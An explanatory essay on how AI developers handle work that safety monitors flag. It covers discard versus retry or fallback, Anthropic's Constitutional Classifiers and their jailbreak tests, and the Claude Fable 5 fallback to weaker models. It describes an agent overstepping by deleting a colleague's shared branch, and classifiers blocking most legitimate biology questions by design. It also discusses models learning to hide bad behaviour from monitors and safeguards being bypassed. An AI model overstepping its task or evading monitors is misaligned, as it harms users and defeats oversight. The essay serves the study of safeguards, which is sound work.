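# Discarding or repairing flagged AI work, and what each does to deployment incentives

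## What can be done with AI work that a check has flagged

Companies that offer AI systems to the public usually put checks around them. A check may cover what a user asks for, what the model writes in reply, or what an AI agent (a model that acts through tools, such as by running commands on a computer) is about to do. When a check flags something as unacceptable, the company can discard the work or try to repair it. The choice affects how much use people get from the system, how long they put up with the check, and whether anyone corrects the fault in the model that triggered it.

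Such a check is called a *monitor*, and it can be a person who approves each step or a program. A *classifier* is an automated monitor that sorts work into allowed and blocked. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind plan for the safety of advanced AI, lists classifiers that output a probability of harm, methods that use the model's internal activations, and manual audits of the model's outputs. A *flag* is a monitor's judgment that a particular request, output or action should not go ahead as it is.

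### Two kinds of error

Monitors make two kinds of mistake. A *false positive* is acceptable work that a monitor flags, and a *false negative* is unacceptable work that it lets through. Engineers usually report both as rates. In Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an account of a monitor for the company's coding agent, the false-positive rate is the fraction of benign actions that the monitor blocks, and the false-negative rate is the fraction of dangerous actions that it misses.

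Developers can trade false negatives for false positives, or the reverse, by moving the *threshold*, the score above which the monitor flags an action. In an invented example, an agent proposes 10,000 actions in a week, 50 of them harmful. With the threshold at 0.8, the monitor catches 35 of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 20 of the 9,950 harmless ones. If the developer lowers the threshold to 0.3 to reduce misses, the monitor catches 47 harmful actions but wrongly flags 500 harmless ones. The false-negative rate falls from 30% to 6%, while the false-positive rate rises from 0.2% to 5%. Because harmless actions are so much more common than harmful ones, even a 5% false-positive rate means that 500 of the 547 flags, about nine in ten, are mistakes.

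The 492 actions that score between 0.3 and 0.8 make up a *safety margin*, a band of probably harmless work that the developer blocks on purpose so that fewer harmful items get through. If the developer discards all flagged work, it loses 480 good actions to catch twelve more harmful ones. If most of that work can still reach the user in some other form, the developer loses much less and can more easily accept a cautious threshold.

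### Discard and repair

Manufacturers face the same choice over a defective part, and they call the two options scrap and rework. ISO 9000, the international vocabulary of quality management, defines both terms. Scrapping a product means precluding its originally intended use, according to *Scrap*, a European Union Agency for Railways glossary entry that quotes the standard. Reworking it means making it conform to the requirements, according to the agency's *Rework*.

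To *discard* flagged AI work is to throw it away without replacing it. The system may refuse the whole request, block a single output or action, or end the session. If a check flags the work while the developer is collecting training data, the developer may drop that example from the dataset.

*Repairing* flagged work means replacing or changing it so that the user can still get the task done. In a *retry*, the same model tries again, with or without an explanation of why the monitor stopped it. An *edit* changes only the faulty part. In a *fallback*, a different model, usually a weaker one, answers instead. Retraining is also a form of repair, but it changes the model and comes too late for the user whose task set off the flag.

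In an invented example, a user asks a coding agent to tidy a repository, the store of code and past versions that a programming team shares. The agent plans to reformat some files, remove unused code and delete a branch, a separate line of work in the repository, from the team's server. The branch looks abandoned because it hasn't changed in four months, but it contains a colleague's unfinished work. The monitor flags the deletion, either in the plan or when the agent issues the command. Anthropic's account includes a similar real case, in which an agent tried to delete remote branches after a user asked it to "clean up old branches."

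| Response | What the user receives | What the developer learns | What changes in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discard: refusal | A message that declines the whole request, harmless tidying included | That this request led to a flag, but not how the rest of the work would have gone | Nothing |
| Discard: blocked action | Tidied files; the branch stays, and so does the question of what to do with old branches | Which action the monitor stopped, and what led up to it | Nothing |
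| Discard: ended session | A half-tidied repository to finish by hand | The steps up to the flag and none after it | Nothing |
| Discard: dropped training example | Nothing, since the session took place in training and no user was waiting | How often such sessions occur, if someone keeps count | Nothing in the present model; the next version does not learn from this session |
| Repair: retry | Tidied files and, after a short delay, a safer proposal, such as deleting only the user's own finished branches | Whether the same model can find an acceptable way to do the task | Nothing |
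| Repair: edit | Tidied files, with a list of old branches in place of the deletion | What the correction was, which may later serve as a training example | Nothing |
| Repair: fallback | A tidied repository, perhaps less well done | Whether another model avoids the same step | Nothing |
| Repair: retraining | Nothing today; later, a version that should ask before it deletes shared branches | Whether the new version draws fewer flags of this kind | Its tendency to delete, if the training works |

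How much the developer learns depends on the records it keeps. A company that discards the work can still log it, while a company that repairs everything smoothly may keep no log. The form of a refusal also matters. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a program that calls Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, gets back an empty answer, a code that marks the refusal and, in most cases, a policy area such as "cyber." That is enough for the program to send the request to another model, so when one party discards work, another can use the refusal to start a repair.

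Retrying can also end in discarding the work. In *OSGuard* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer's screen and keyboard, when a monitor blocks an action, the agent gets feedback and proposes another from the same point. If the monitor approves none of a fixed number of attempts, the episode ends and counts as a failure. Most retry systems need some limit like this, so a developer who has chosen retries has usually also chosen when to give up and discard the work.

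### Output and disposition

Most of the responses in the table don't change the model because they act on an *output*, something the model produced. A *disposition* is a model's lasting tendency to behave a certain way in certain situations. In the example, the output is a command to delete one branch, and the disposition is a readiness to delete whatever looks unused without first finding out whose it is. The disposition lies in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so it will still be there when the next user asks the model to tidy up.

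Retries can obscure this. An agent that has just been told why its action was denied may well leave shared branches alone for the rest of the session. But the denial is only in that session's context, and a new session starts without it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) describes a fragile glass that does not break when struck because it is wrapped in packing material. On the common reading, the glass is as fragile as ever, and the packing only blocks the process that would have led from the blow to the breakage. A monitor similarly blocks a model's bad output without making the model less disposed to produce it. Some philosophers, including Choi and Gundersen, argue instead that the wrapped glass is no longer disposed to break when struck, only disposed to break when struck without its packing. This dispute probably doesn't matter to a developer, since both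 sides expect the unwrapped glass to break. Bad output can still get through, because a company may put the same model into a second product that has no monitor, and any monitor misses some cases.

Quality managers distinguish a correction from a corrective action. A glossary from the International Atomic Energy Agency defines a correction as "action to eliminate a detected nonconformity," such as rework, and a corrective action as one that eliminates the cause so that the fault does not come back. Blocking the deletion is at most a correction, while retraining is an attempt at corrective action.

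AI policy documents make a similar distinction. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats safeguards "baked into the model parameters" separately from monitoring and control during use. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for companies that fall under the EU's AI Act, uses "propensities" to mean roughly the same as "dispositions". Its examples of safety measures list filtering a model's inputs and outputs separately from changing the model's behaviour, for instance by fine-tuning it to refuse certain requests.

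The same list includes filtering training data that might produce undesirable propensities, which makes the dropped training example a slightly awkward case. Dropping it keeps one bad example out of the next version's training but doesn't train the model toward the opposite behavior. The tendency may still develop if it has other sources in the data.

Retraining is the only response in the table that developers use to change a tendency the model already has. Rewarding the model for drawing no flags can teach it to avoid the deletion, but it can also teach it to delete in a way the monitor doesn't detect. Shah and colleagues suggest that developers may want to avoid using a monitor as a training signal because the system could end up "hiding the bad behavior rather than removing it." Under the Commission's chapter, companies report the limits of their safety measures, and the chapter's example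 is training on bad behaviour that makes later instances harder to identify.

### Misuse and misbehaviour

So far the user has wanted something innocent and the agent has gone too far by itself, which is *misbehaviour*. Now suppose the user is a contractor with a grudge who asks the agent to delete the shared branch because the colleague's work is on it. This is *misuse*, because the user wants something harmful. The command is identical in both cases, and the monitor may flag it with the same score.

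Shah and colleagues make this distinction more precisely. In misuse, the user intentionally instructs the system to cause harm against the developer's intent. In misalignment, the system knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend, and in a mistake it does so without knowing. Misbehaviour includes both misalignment and mistakes. It also includes what Anthropic's engineers call overeager behaviour, where an agent is trying to help but takes more initiative than the user would approve. The tidying agent could be overeager or mistaken about whose branch it was, and the flag alone is not enough to tell which.

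The difference between misuse and misbehaviour matters when checking whether the underlying disposition is gone. In misuse, the disposition is a willingness to comply with harmful requests, while in misbehaviour it is a tendency to overstep without being asked. Training a model to refuse saboteurs may therefore not make it more careful with an honest user's branches.

The distinction between misuse and misbehaviour matters for repair too. When an AI misbehaves, repair can nearly always save something, because the user had a legitimate task. In true misuse there may be nothing to save. If a user wants to destroy a colleague's work, a retry that finds a gentler way to do it is no improvement. Under a misuse monitor, repair mostly saves false positives, such as a security teacher's question that resembles an attacker's. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues,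 2026) applies this reasoning in a monitor for agents with three verdicts: proceed, update and refuse. The monitor was trained to refuse when the user's own request was harmful, and to return an update, meaning feedback for a revised plan, when hostile instructions had contaminated an otherwise legitimate task. Such planted instructions fall between misuse and misbehaviour, because someone wants harm, though not necessarily the user, and the AI's fault is its readiness to follow instructions from text it shouldn't obey.

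### Three questions for any response

The flagged item may be only a small part of the useful work lost. Ending the session over one branch also loses the work on formatting and dead code. Even a successful repair has a *handling cost*, which is the lost work, delay, computing and human attention that result from one flag. Sun and colleagues tested an agent built on the model Qwen3-32B with two monitors in turn, on tasks where tool results contained planted instructions. With an earlier monitor that gives only a safe-or-unsafe verdict, the agent completed 0.59% of the legitimate tasks. With the three-verdict monitor it completed 61.59%, while the share of attacks that succeeded rose from 4.24% to 6.05%. The monitors were also trained differently, so the extra verdict can't explain the whole gap, but training differences alone are unlikely to account for sixty points.

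Discarding flagged work can push people to weaken the monitor when good work is lost. A user who keeps losing good work can switch the monitor off or move to a product without one, and a developer who keeps hearing complaints can raise the threshold for flagging or exempt certain customers. Human monitoring weakens too. Users of Anthropic's coding agent who are repeatedly asked to approve actions stop paying close attention to what they approve. A monitor that performs very well in a test may therefore protect very little after a few months of use if the response to its flags is too burdensome for the people who work with it.

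When flagged work is repaired, the model's disposition to produce such work may disappear, stay the same, or become harder to detect. The number of finished tasks doesn't distinguish these outcomes, since a good repair system finishes the task in any case. A better starting point is the *raw flag rate*, the share of work that the monitor flags before any repair. If that rate stays level from one version of the model to the next, the disposition has probably survived. A fall is harder to interpret when the developer has trained the model on the monitor's verdicts, because the rate drops whether the model has stopped deleting shared branches or now deletes them unnoticed. Telling these apart takes a check that wasn't used in training, such as a person searching the repository afterwards for missing branches.

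## Blocking outright: Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers discard flagged work by blocking a request before the model answers it or stopping an answer partway through. Anthropic built them to prevent one kind of misuse, help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They mainly target the *jailbreak*, a way of wording a request that gets a model to answer when its safety training should have made it refuse. As with any misuse monitor, almost all the useful work they discard comes from false positives.

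### From a written list to a blocked answer

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts from a *constitution*, a list in ordinary language of the content the system should forbid or allow. The chemical-weapons list forbids content on topics such as producing the most tightly controlled agents or getting around export controls. It allows content on topics such as school chemistry, the safe storage of household chemicals and the chemistry of cooking.

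A language model without safety training then writes requests and answers for every category on the list. The researchers vary these examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known attacks. They add a pool of harmless conversations and train two more language models, the classifiers, to tell the forbidden examples from the rest. Adding training examples from the allowed half of the list raised the classifiers' robustness by over 40%, probably because a classifier trained on plenty of harmless chemistry can use a lower threshold without flagging all of it.

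One classifier reads the user's input and can block it. The other reads the model's answer as it appears, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. After each token it estimates how likely it is that the complete answer will be harmful, and the system stops the answer at the first token *n* where

P(complete answer is harmful | tokens 1 to *n*) > θ

with θ as the threshold. The user keeps whatever has already appeared on the screen. In a test on 10,000 answers to jailbreak prompts, the cut came too late to keep harmful content from the user in 117 cases. The system can't take a stop back, however, so one brief spike in the estimate costs an innocent user the whole remainder of the answer.

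Before deployment, Sharma and colleagues decided how much good work they were prepared to lose, which limited how cautious the monitor could be. On WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, they allowed at most 0.5 percentage points of extra refusals in multi-turn conversations and a false-positive rate of at most 5% on single questions. On OR-Bench, a set of prompts that tests for needless refusals, they allowed at most five extra points. Within those limits, they chose the classifier thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks.

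### The prototype and the first version

Anthropic invited outsiders to attack an earlier prototype for rewards of up to $15,000, and 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying. None found a *universal jailbreak*, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly every question in a dangerous field. But the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, the company's chat service. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a summary of the research for general readers, says that such a system "might not be practical to deploy."

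The researchers then lengthened the list of allowed content, trained on more varied data, recalibrated the thresholds and built the classifiers from a smaller model. When they applied this method to the prototype's constitution, refusals fell from 44% of traffic to about 1.74%.

The best-known figures come from a version with the narrower chemical-weapons constitution. The classifiers cut the success rate of a set of machine-generated jailbreaks against Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86% to 4.4%. The researchers had removed prompts that failed even on a model without safety training, so the 86% isn't an average attacker's success rate. In a random sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points (about 19 conversations), which wasn't statistically significant. They also added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Much of that came from processing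 inputs, because inputs averaged about 19,000 tokens in a sample of traffic and answers about 600.

### A second look before blocking

A year later, in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) wrote that refusals and computing cost had limited the first system's use. They made two main changes.

First, they replaced the separate input and output classifiers with an *exchange classifier*, which evaluates each answer together with its request. An answer that looks harmless by itself may look harmful beside the request, and vice versa.

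The second change was to screen in two stages. In the final system, a *linear probe* checks all traffic. The probe scores harmfulness by taking a weighted sum of the guarded model's internal activations, the long lists of numbers the model produces as it reads and writes. The model computes these activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. In the paper's illustration, a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while even a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion.

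If the probe's score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a stronger classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Only a high final score leads to a block. The researchers also trained the probe on scores averaged over 16 tokens, so a single odd word would be less likely to trigger it.

Anthropic tested the system on live Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026. This was a "shadow" deployment, in which a monitor scores real requests without acting on them. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the full system flagged 0.05%. In every ten million requests, about 550,000 would get a second look and 5,000 of those would be blocked. The other 545,000 would need only some extra computing and perhaps a short delay. If the probe alone had decided, about 110 times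 as many requests would have been blocked. The probe can therefore be far more cautious than a monitor that blocks every answer it flags.

### What the refusal rates mean

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the company's summary of the newer work, describes the refusal rate as 87% lower than the original system's. That figure compares 0.05% with 0.38%, but the two numbers measure different things. The 0.38% is the increase in the refusal rate over an unguarded model, counted in whole conversations. The 0.05% is the share of individual queries that the newer system flagged, rightly or wrongly. A conversation can contain many queries, so the same monitor would tend to show a higher rate per conversation than per query.

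*Constitutional Classifiers++* makes a fairer comparison by reporting refusal rates on production traffic for the researchers' own version of the older system and for three later designs. The table below adds the number of blocks each rate implies. A "high-risk vulnerability" is an attack that got the guarded model to answer more than five of eight test questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

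| System | Refusal rate | Blocked per ten million requests | Computing overhead (older system = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities per thousand attack queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older system, separate input and output classifiers | 0.073% | 7,300 | 100 | 0.01871 |
| Exchange classifier on all traffic | 0.038% | 3,800 | 150 | 0.00885 |
| Two stages, both separate classifiers | 0.036% | 3,600 | 27.8 | 0.00878 |
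| Final system, probe first | 0.050% | 5,000 | 3.5 | 0.00505 |

On this measure, the final system blocks about 32% fewer requests than the older one, a much smaller reduction than 87%. The last step cut computing eightfold and improved resistance to attack, but the final system blocks more requests than either intermediate design. These rates come from different periods of traffic, though, and the attackers faced partly different questions, so I wouldn't rely on the small differences.

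Blocking 5,000 of ten million requests, an average of 0.05%, is negligible for most people, but the blocks don't fall evenly. Suppose, as an invented example, that virologists send 20,000 of the requests and receive 4,000 of the blocks. They lose one request in five, while everyone else loses about one in ten thousand.

The first version's results show this kind of concentration. On chat questions about chemistry, the classifiers blocked 3.4% beyond what the model itself refused, about nine times the general increase. They wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad exam-style test, and 26.05% of those in GPQA, a graduate-level test. Sharma and colleagues found that larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes at the same level of robustness, so part of the problem was the classifiers' limited competence in chemistry.

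Some blocks on specialists' legitimate questions are closer to policy than to error. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes the classifiers prepared for their first production use, on Claude Opus 4. They blocked 72.3% of the items in a test of practical virology, counting a block on either the question or the answer. Anthropic presents this as evidence of good coverage, although the test's makers had left out some clearly hazardous material. A virologist with an innocent reason to ask such questions would have about seven in ten blocked. Anthropic later launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology queries deliberately blocked.

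### Improving the monitor or loosening it

A developer under pressure from false positives can raise the threshold of its existing monitor. In the earlier example of an agent's 10,000 actions, that would avoid flagging 480 good actions but miss another twelve harmful ones. A more precise monitor could avoid flagging many of the 480 and still catch the twelve.

Engineers distinguish a better monitor from a changed threshold by plotting the share of harmful items that a monitor catches against the share of harmless items that it flags (the false-positive rate) at every possible threshold. Changing the threshold moves to a different point on the same curve, while a better monitor has a higher curve. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, describes an intermediate step between the two systems and compares its candidate classifiers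 this way. It focuses on false-positive rates between 0.1% and 10%, because performance at the low end decides whether a classifier is fit for production.

By that test, most of what Anthropic did was improvement. The method that cut refusals from 44% to 1.74% also let fewer attacks through, which raising the threshold alone could not have done. But the attackers had aimed at the prototype, so the new classifiers had an easier test. The exchange classifier is better evidence because people attacked it directly. Compared with the older system, it roughly halved both refusals and the rate of serious vulnerabilities. It needed 50% more computing, but the two-stage design then removed that increase.

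Anthropic reports that the classifiers it released to customers in May 2025 were smaller than the ones outsiders had attacked in its public challenge that February and had a lower target for false positives. It says they might therefore be less robust than the challenge suggested. Anthropic seems to have loosened them somewhat for the sake of deployment. But the release candidate blocked 98.3% of a set of earlier attacks, compared with 93.1% for the old prototype, so better training seems to have made up for at least part of the loosening.

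Improving a classifier can also make it wrongly flag more of the questions specialists ask. In one trial, Anthropic retrained a classifier on variations of newly discovered attacks, and the success rate of later attacks fell from 11% to 0.53%. But false positives on graduate-level biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. The company expected training on more examples of harmless advanced biology to fix this.

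Anthropic also relieved the pressure in two ways that did not require raising the threshold for everyone. First, it kept the scope narrow. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) notes that the first production classifiers dealt only with biological weapons. Second, it offered vetted organisations exemptions from certain blocks, while continuing to monitor them. Exemptions weaken the monitor for those customers, and the safeguards report lists their abuse among the ways an attacker might get help. But they restore work to the customers who lose the most of it to blocking, which a small change in the general threshold would hardly do.

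The pressure led to better classifiers more than to weaker ones, probably in part because of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a public commitment on the safety of its models. The policy required protection against persistent misuse for any model that might seriously help a novice obtain such weapons, so greater precision was the main way left to reduce the classifiers' drawbacks. A company without such a requirement could have answered the same complaints much more easily by adjusting the threshold so that the classifiers blocked less.

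### The model behind the classifiers

The classifiers did not change the model they guarded, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Sharma and colleagues count it as an advantage that their method needs no change to the model's fine-tuning. The fall from 86% to 4.4% was in what reached the user, and the model itself was as likely as before to answer those prompts. This became visible during the prototype's trial, when a software error let some participants receive up to 128 more tokens of an answer after the output classifier had flagged it.

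The researchers left the model itself alone partly because, in preliminary experiments, training it on examples of successful attacks did not reliably remove harmful behaviour in other settings. For instance, training on ordinary text did not reliably generalise to computer code. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues add that building the defence into the main model risks side effects on its performance and makes later patches harder. A separate classifier takes less than an hour to retrain and another hour or two to evaluate, although putting it into production can take days.

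The drawback is that for content covered by a vetted customer's exemption, the model's own refusals are the only safeguard. The drop in refusals from 0.073% to 0.050% is also not evidence about the model's disposition, because the monitor changed between the two measurements. To learn whether a newer Claude is less willing to help with weapons, Anthropic would have to test it with the classifiers off. *Constitutional Classifiers++* leaves work on the model itself for the future, and suggests that developers could use the classifiers' signals to guide how the model generates text or train the model to resist more attacks on its own.

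## Passing a blocked request to a weaker model: Claude Fable 5

When Anthropic's earlier classifiers blocked a request, the user got no answer or only the first part of one. Claude Fable 5, released on June 9, 2026, has the same kind of monitors, covering many more topics, but most requests they flag now go to an older, weaker Claude model.

Fable 5 belongs to a tier that Anthropic calls Mythos-class, above the Opus models that had been its best. The company had given the first model in this tier only to selected defenders of computer systems, because attackers could have used it too. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report on the release, describes Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 as two configurations of one model with the same weights. Vetted partners get Mythos 5 with some safeguards lifted, while everyone else gets Fable 5 with the safeguards on. Comparing the two on the same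 tasks gives a fairly direct measure of how much work is lost because of the monitors.

### From flag to answer

According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, a help page that covers Fable 5 and its two successors, classifiers check every request and everything else the model reads, including files, search results, stored memory and material from connected services. A document can therefore trigger a flag even when the user has typed nothing unusual.

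When a classifier flags a request to Fable, the system reruns it on an Opus model in the same conversation. The user sees a notice of the switch and a label showing which model wrote the answer. The conversation then stays with Opus until the user switches back by hand. The flagged text remains in the conversation after that and may set off the classifier again, so Anthropic suggests editing the earlier message. After one flag, the user can lose Fable's help with the rest of the conversation as well as the flagged request.

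Users can turn off automatic switching. If they do, a flag pauses the conversation, and they can either rewrite the message or send it to a weaker model. The setting does not affect the classifiers.

The model that takes over, and the charge for the block, depend on the topic:

| Flagged request | Model that answers instead | Charge if the block comes before any output |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity, such as writing exploits or malware | Claude Opus 4.8 | No |
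| Much dual-use biology, such as virology, toxicology and drug design | Claude Opus 5 | Yes |
| A narrow set of tasks in building frontier language models | Claude Opus 5 | Yes |
| Attempts to extract the model's reasoning | None | Yes |

The last row concerns *distillation*, in which someone trains a competing model on Claude's output. At launch, these requests fell back to Opus 4.8 like the others, according to Anthropic's release announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic now blocks attempts to extract reasoning instead of passing them to a weaker model, possibly because a weaker model's reasoning is still worth copying.

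The API, through which other companies' programs call the model, has no fallback by default. A program whose request is blocked gets back only a coded refusal. Its developer can write a fallback or, as the system card explains, opt in to one that Anthropic runs. If the developer does neither, the system discards the flagged work. The same classifier can therefore lead to work being repaired in Anthropic's own apps but discarded in another company's product.

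If a block comes partway through an answer, the customer pays for the input and whatever Fable had already written, plus the Opus answer at Opus rates. After the switch, Opus can't reuse the stored processing that makes a long conversation cheaper, so Anthropic gives a credit for this.

Customers who pay by the token can therefore pay for a refusal. If a biologist attached 100,000 tokens of papers to a request, a block before the first word of the answer would cost about 80 cents at Fable 5.2's price of $8 per million input tokens, and the answer from Opus 5 would cost extra. A blocked cybersecurity request of the same length would cost nothing until Opus began work. Anthropic says the charge is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, and that the charged categories had its lowest false-positive rates as of September 2026. But those rates depend on which requests Anthropic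 considers acceptable. A drug designer working in a field that the company blocks on purpose would still pay for a blocked request, even though it may not count as a false positive.

### How much work the fallback saves

One way to value a fallback is to score the same system twice, first with the weaker model's answers included and then with every refusal counted as a failure. Vals AI, a company that tests models on economically useful tasks, did this with Fable 5. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, a June 2026 article in the newsletter The Batch, gives the results:

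| Test | With fallback to Opus 4.8 | Refusals counted as failures | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) | 93.18% | 55.56% | 37.62 points |
| Vals Index (overall score) | 75.14% | 74.92% | 0.22 points |

On GPQA Diamond, Opus 4.8 supplied about two in five of the correct answers. Without those answers, Fable 5 dropped from second place to 94th. The overall index hardly changed, because few of its tasks involved the blocked subjects. Vals AI found that the safeguards blocked nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions, so a biologist would have had a very different experience of the product than an accountant.

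These figures probably overstate how much the fallback helps someone at a keyboard, who could paste a refused question into Opus 4.8 in a few seconds. The fallback can help more when an agent works unattended for hours, because a refusal may end the whole job.

The scores also don't show how much better Fable would have done on the flagged questions. On GPQA Diamond the difference must have been small. At most 44.44% of the questions were refused, and Opus 4.8's correct answers to them added 37.62 points, so it got at least 85% of the refused questions right. The loss could be larger on longer work, since Anthropic says Fable 5's lead over its other models is largest on long and complex tasks.

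Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks with checkable outcomes, gives some idea of that loss. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the exam's evaluators reported that the safeguards refused about 35% of the tasks and that some tasks switched to Opus 4.8 partway through. The pass rate was 22.8% on tasks Fable 5 completed by itself and 17.6% on those that switched, for a composite rate of 22.0%. Opus 4.8 scored 15.8% in the comparison with Fable's own tasks.

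The 22.8% and 17.6% pass rates come from different tasks, so the gap between them doesn't measure how much the fallback lowers performance. The classifiers diverted tasks because of their subject matter, mostly science, and those tasks might be harder or easier for any model. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 23.8% in the comparison with Fable's own tasks and 24.0% in the composite comparison, which is a weak sign that the diverted tasks weren't much harder. The published numbers also don't quite fit together. If 35% of the tasks had a pass rate of 17.6% and the rest had 22.8%, the overall rate would be 21.0%, so the evaluators may have grouped or weighted the tasks differently.

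Anthropic published a better comparison in September, when it released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are again one model with two levels of safeguards. *Made with Fable 5.1* reports scores of 60.9% for Mythos 5.1 and 55.8% for Fable 5.1 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of agents that work through a computer's command line. In the Fable 5.1 run, Opus 4.8 took over the tasks that the cybersecurity classifiers flagged, so the 5.1-point gap is work lost despite the fallback.

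paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, a software developer's blog post, quotes Anthropic's footnote, which attributes the gap to "earlier, less precise cyber safeguards." paddo points out that the test's 66 tasks cover subjects such as physics simulation and formal proofs, with no cybersecurity among them. If so, every one of those flags was a false positive. The gap amounts to only three or four tasks, and each score has a standard error of about two points, so its exact size is uncertain.

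Anthropic also ran OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, and gave a zero to any task that the safeguards interrupted. Those zeros lower the OSWorld score, whereas the other test's score is low because it includes the weaker model's mistakes.

### A wide block in exchange for an earlier release

Anthropic set these monitors to flag too much. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company made the safety margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. Anthropic explained that a wide margin reduces misses and gives some protection against people who get slightly past the boundary, because what they reach is mostly harmless.

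The block was widest for biology. In its later account of the biology safeguards, Anthropic argues that waiting for more precise classifiers would have delayed general access to the model by "weeks or months." On this view, a delay would have kept the new model from everyone, while a wide block inconveniences a few people, who still get an answer from a capable model. Most people's work has nothing to do with virology, and fallbacks occurred in under 5% of sessions, according to the launch announcement. A company representative quoted by TechSpot called the arrangement "the best product choice for users."

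The dates roughly support Anthropic's estimate. A more precise biology classifier arrived 59 days after the launch. Fable 5 was off the market for 19 of those days, for reasons described below, so the early release gave the public about 40 extra days with the model. The gain may have been larger, because Anthropic could learn from live traffic and user complaints. It kept customers' data for 30 days under the launch terms, partly to help identify false positives.

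Still, nobody outside the company can check how long a more precise classifier would have taken without the launch. Biologists already had Opus 4.8, so the fallback left them no worse off than before the launch, but they missed the whole improvement that users in other fields got. That gap probably matters more as a new model becomes the one everybody expects to use. The argument has limits for Anthropic too. In April 2026 it kept Claude Mythos Preview, the first Mythos-class model, from general release until it had stronger safeguards, according to the launch announcement for Fable 5.

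### The monitor from June to November

The largest loss of work in Fable 5's first month came from a government order. On June 12 the United States applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after officials learned that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. The order barred foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic couldn't verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

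Fable 5 came back with a tighter cybersecurity classifier, which Anthropic says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The company acknowledged that the classifier would also flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but didn't say how much more often. The pressure here was to strengthen the monitor, and the fallback probably made that easier to accept, since a programmer whose debugging request was flagged would still get an answer from Opus 4.8.

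Many users didn't realise this was happening. According to paddo, many people complained in July that Fable 5 had become less intelligent. Outside testers then found that the weights hadn't changed and that the classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

Anthropic next relaxed the block on biology. In August it rewrote the biology classifier's constitution to allow more harmless uses, asked internal and outside experts for comments, and retrained the classifier on new data. In Anthropic's tests, these changes reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. Questions about symptoms, lab results and biology courses would now mostly reach Fable 5, while those about virology, toxicology and molecular design would still go to Opus 5.

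The Next Web's headline calls this a loosening (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). Anthropic says the classifier also became better at telling harmless requests from dual-use ones. Both are probably true. The company's diagram shows the boundary moving through the safety margin, so more requests get through by design. To show how much the classifier had improved, Anthropic would have needed to publish the share of harmful requests that the old and new versions caught. It said in its announcement only that the new version would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content.

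The fallback model for flagged biology requests also improved, from Opus 4.8 at launch to Opus 5 by August. In Anthropic's September results, Opus 5 scored 52.3% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, while Fable 5 with its safeguards on scored 42.0%. So for some kinds of work, falling back from Fable 5 to Opus 5 may no longer have been a downgrade. A developer can reduce the performance lost to a flag by using a stronger fallback model, without changing the monitor.

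Fable 5.1, released on September 1, changed both the classifier and the rules on cybersecurity. Users could now ask it to find vulnerabilities in source code, but not to develop exploits for them. Anthropic reports that its newest safeguards "block 60% fewer false positives" and that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, can expect around 60% fewer interventions per session. The two figures are easiest to reconcile if nearly all the earlier interventions in ordinary coding sessions were mistakes. But part of the drop in interventions comes from the new rule, which allows work that Anthropic had previously chosen to block, and the announcement doesn't separate that part from the gain in precision.

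Fable 5.2 followed on November 9. It blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026). Anthropic says its safeguards are as strong as the previous model's. If both statements are right, the monitor itself improved.

| Date (2026) | Change | Looser, tighter or better? | Evidence on lost work | Evidence on harmful requests |
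|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Fable 5 launches with an enlarged safety margin | Tighter than any earlier launch | Fallback in under 5% of sessions | No universal jailbreak from over 1,000 hours of an outside bug bounty |
| June 30 | New cybersecurity classifier | Tighter | More false positives in coding, with no figure | Blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases |
| August 7 | New biology classifier | Looser, and probably better | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks | A general statement that it still catches harmful and dual-use research |
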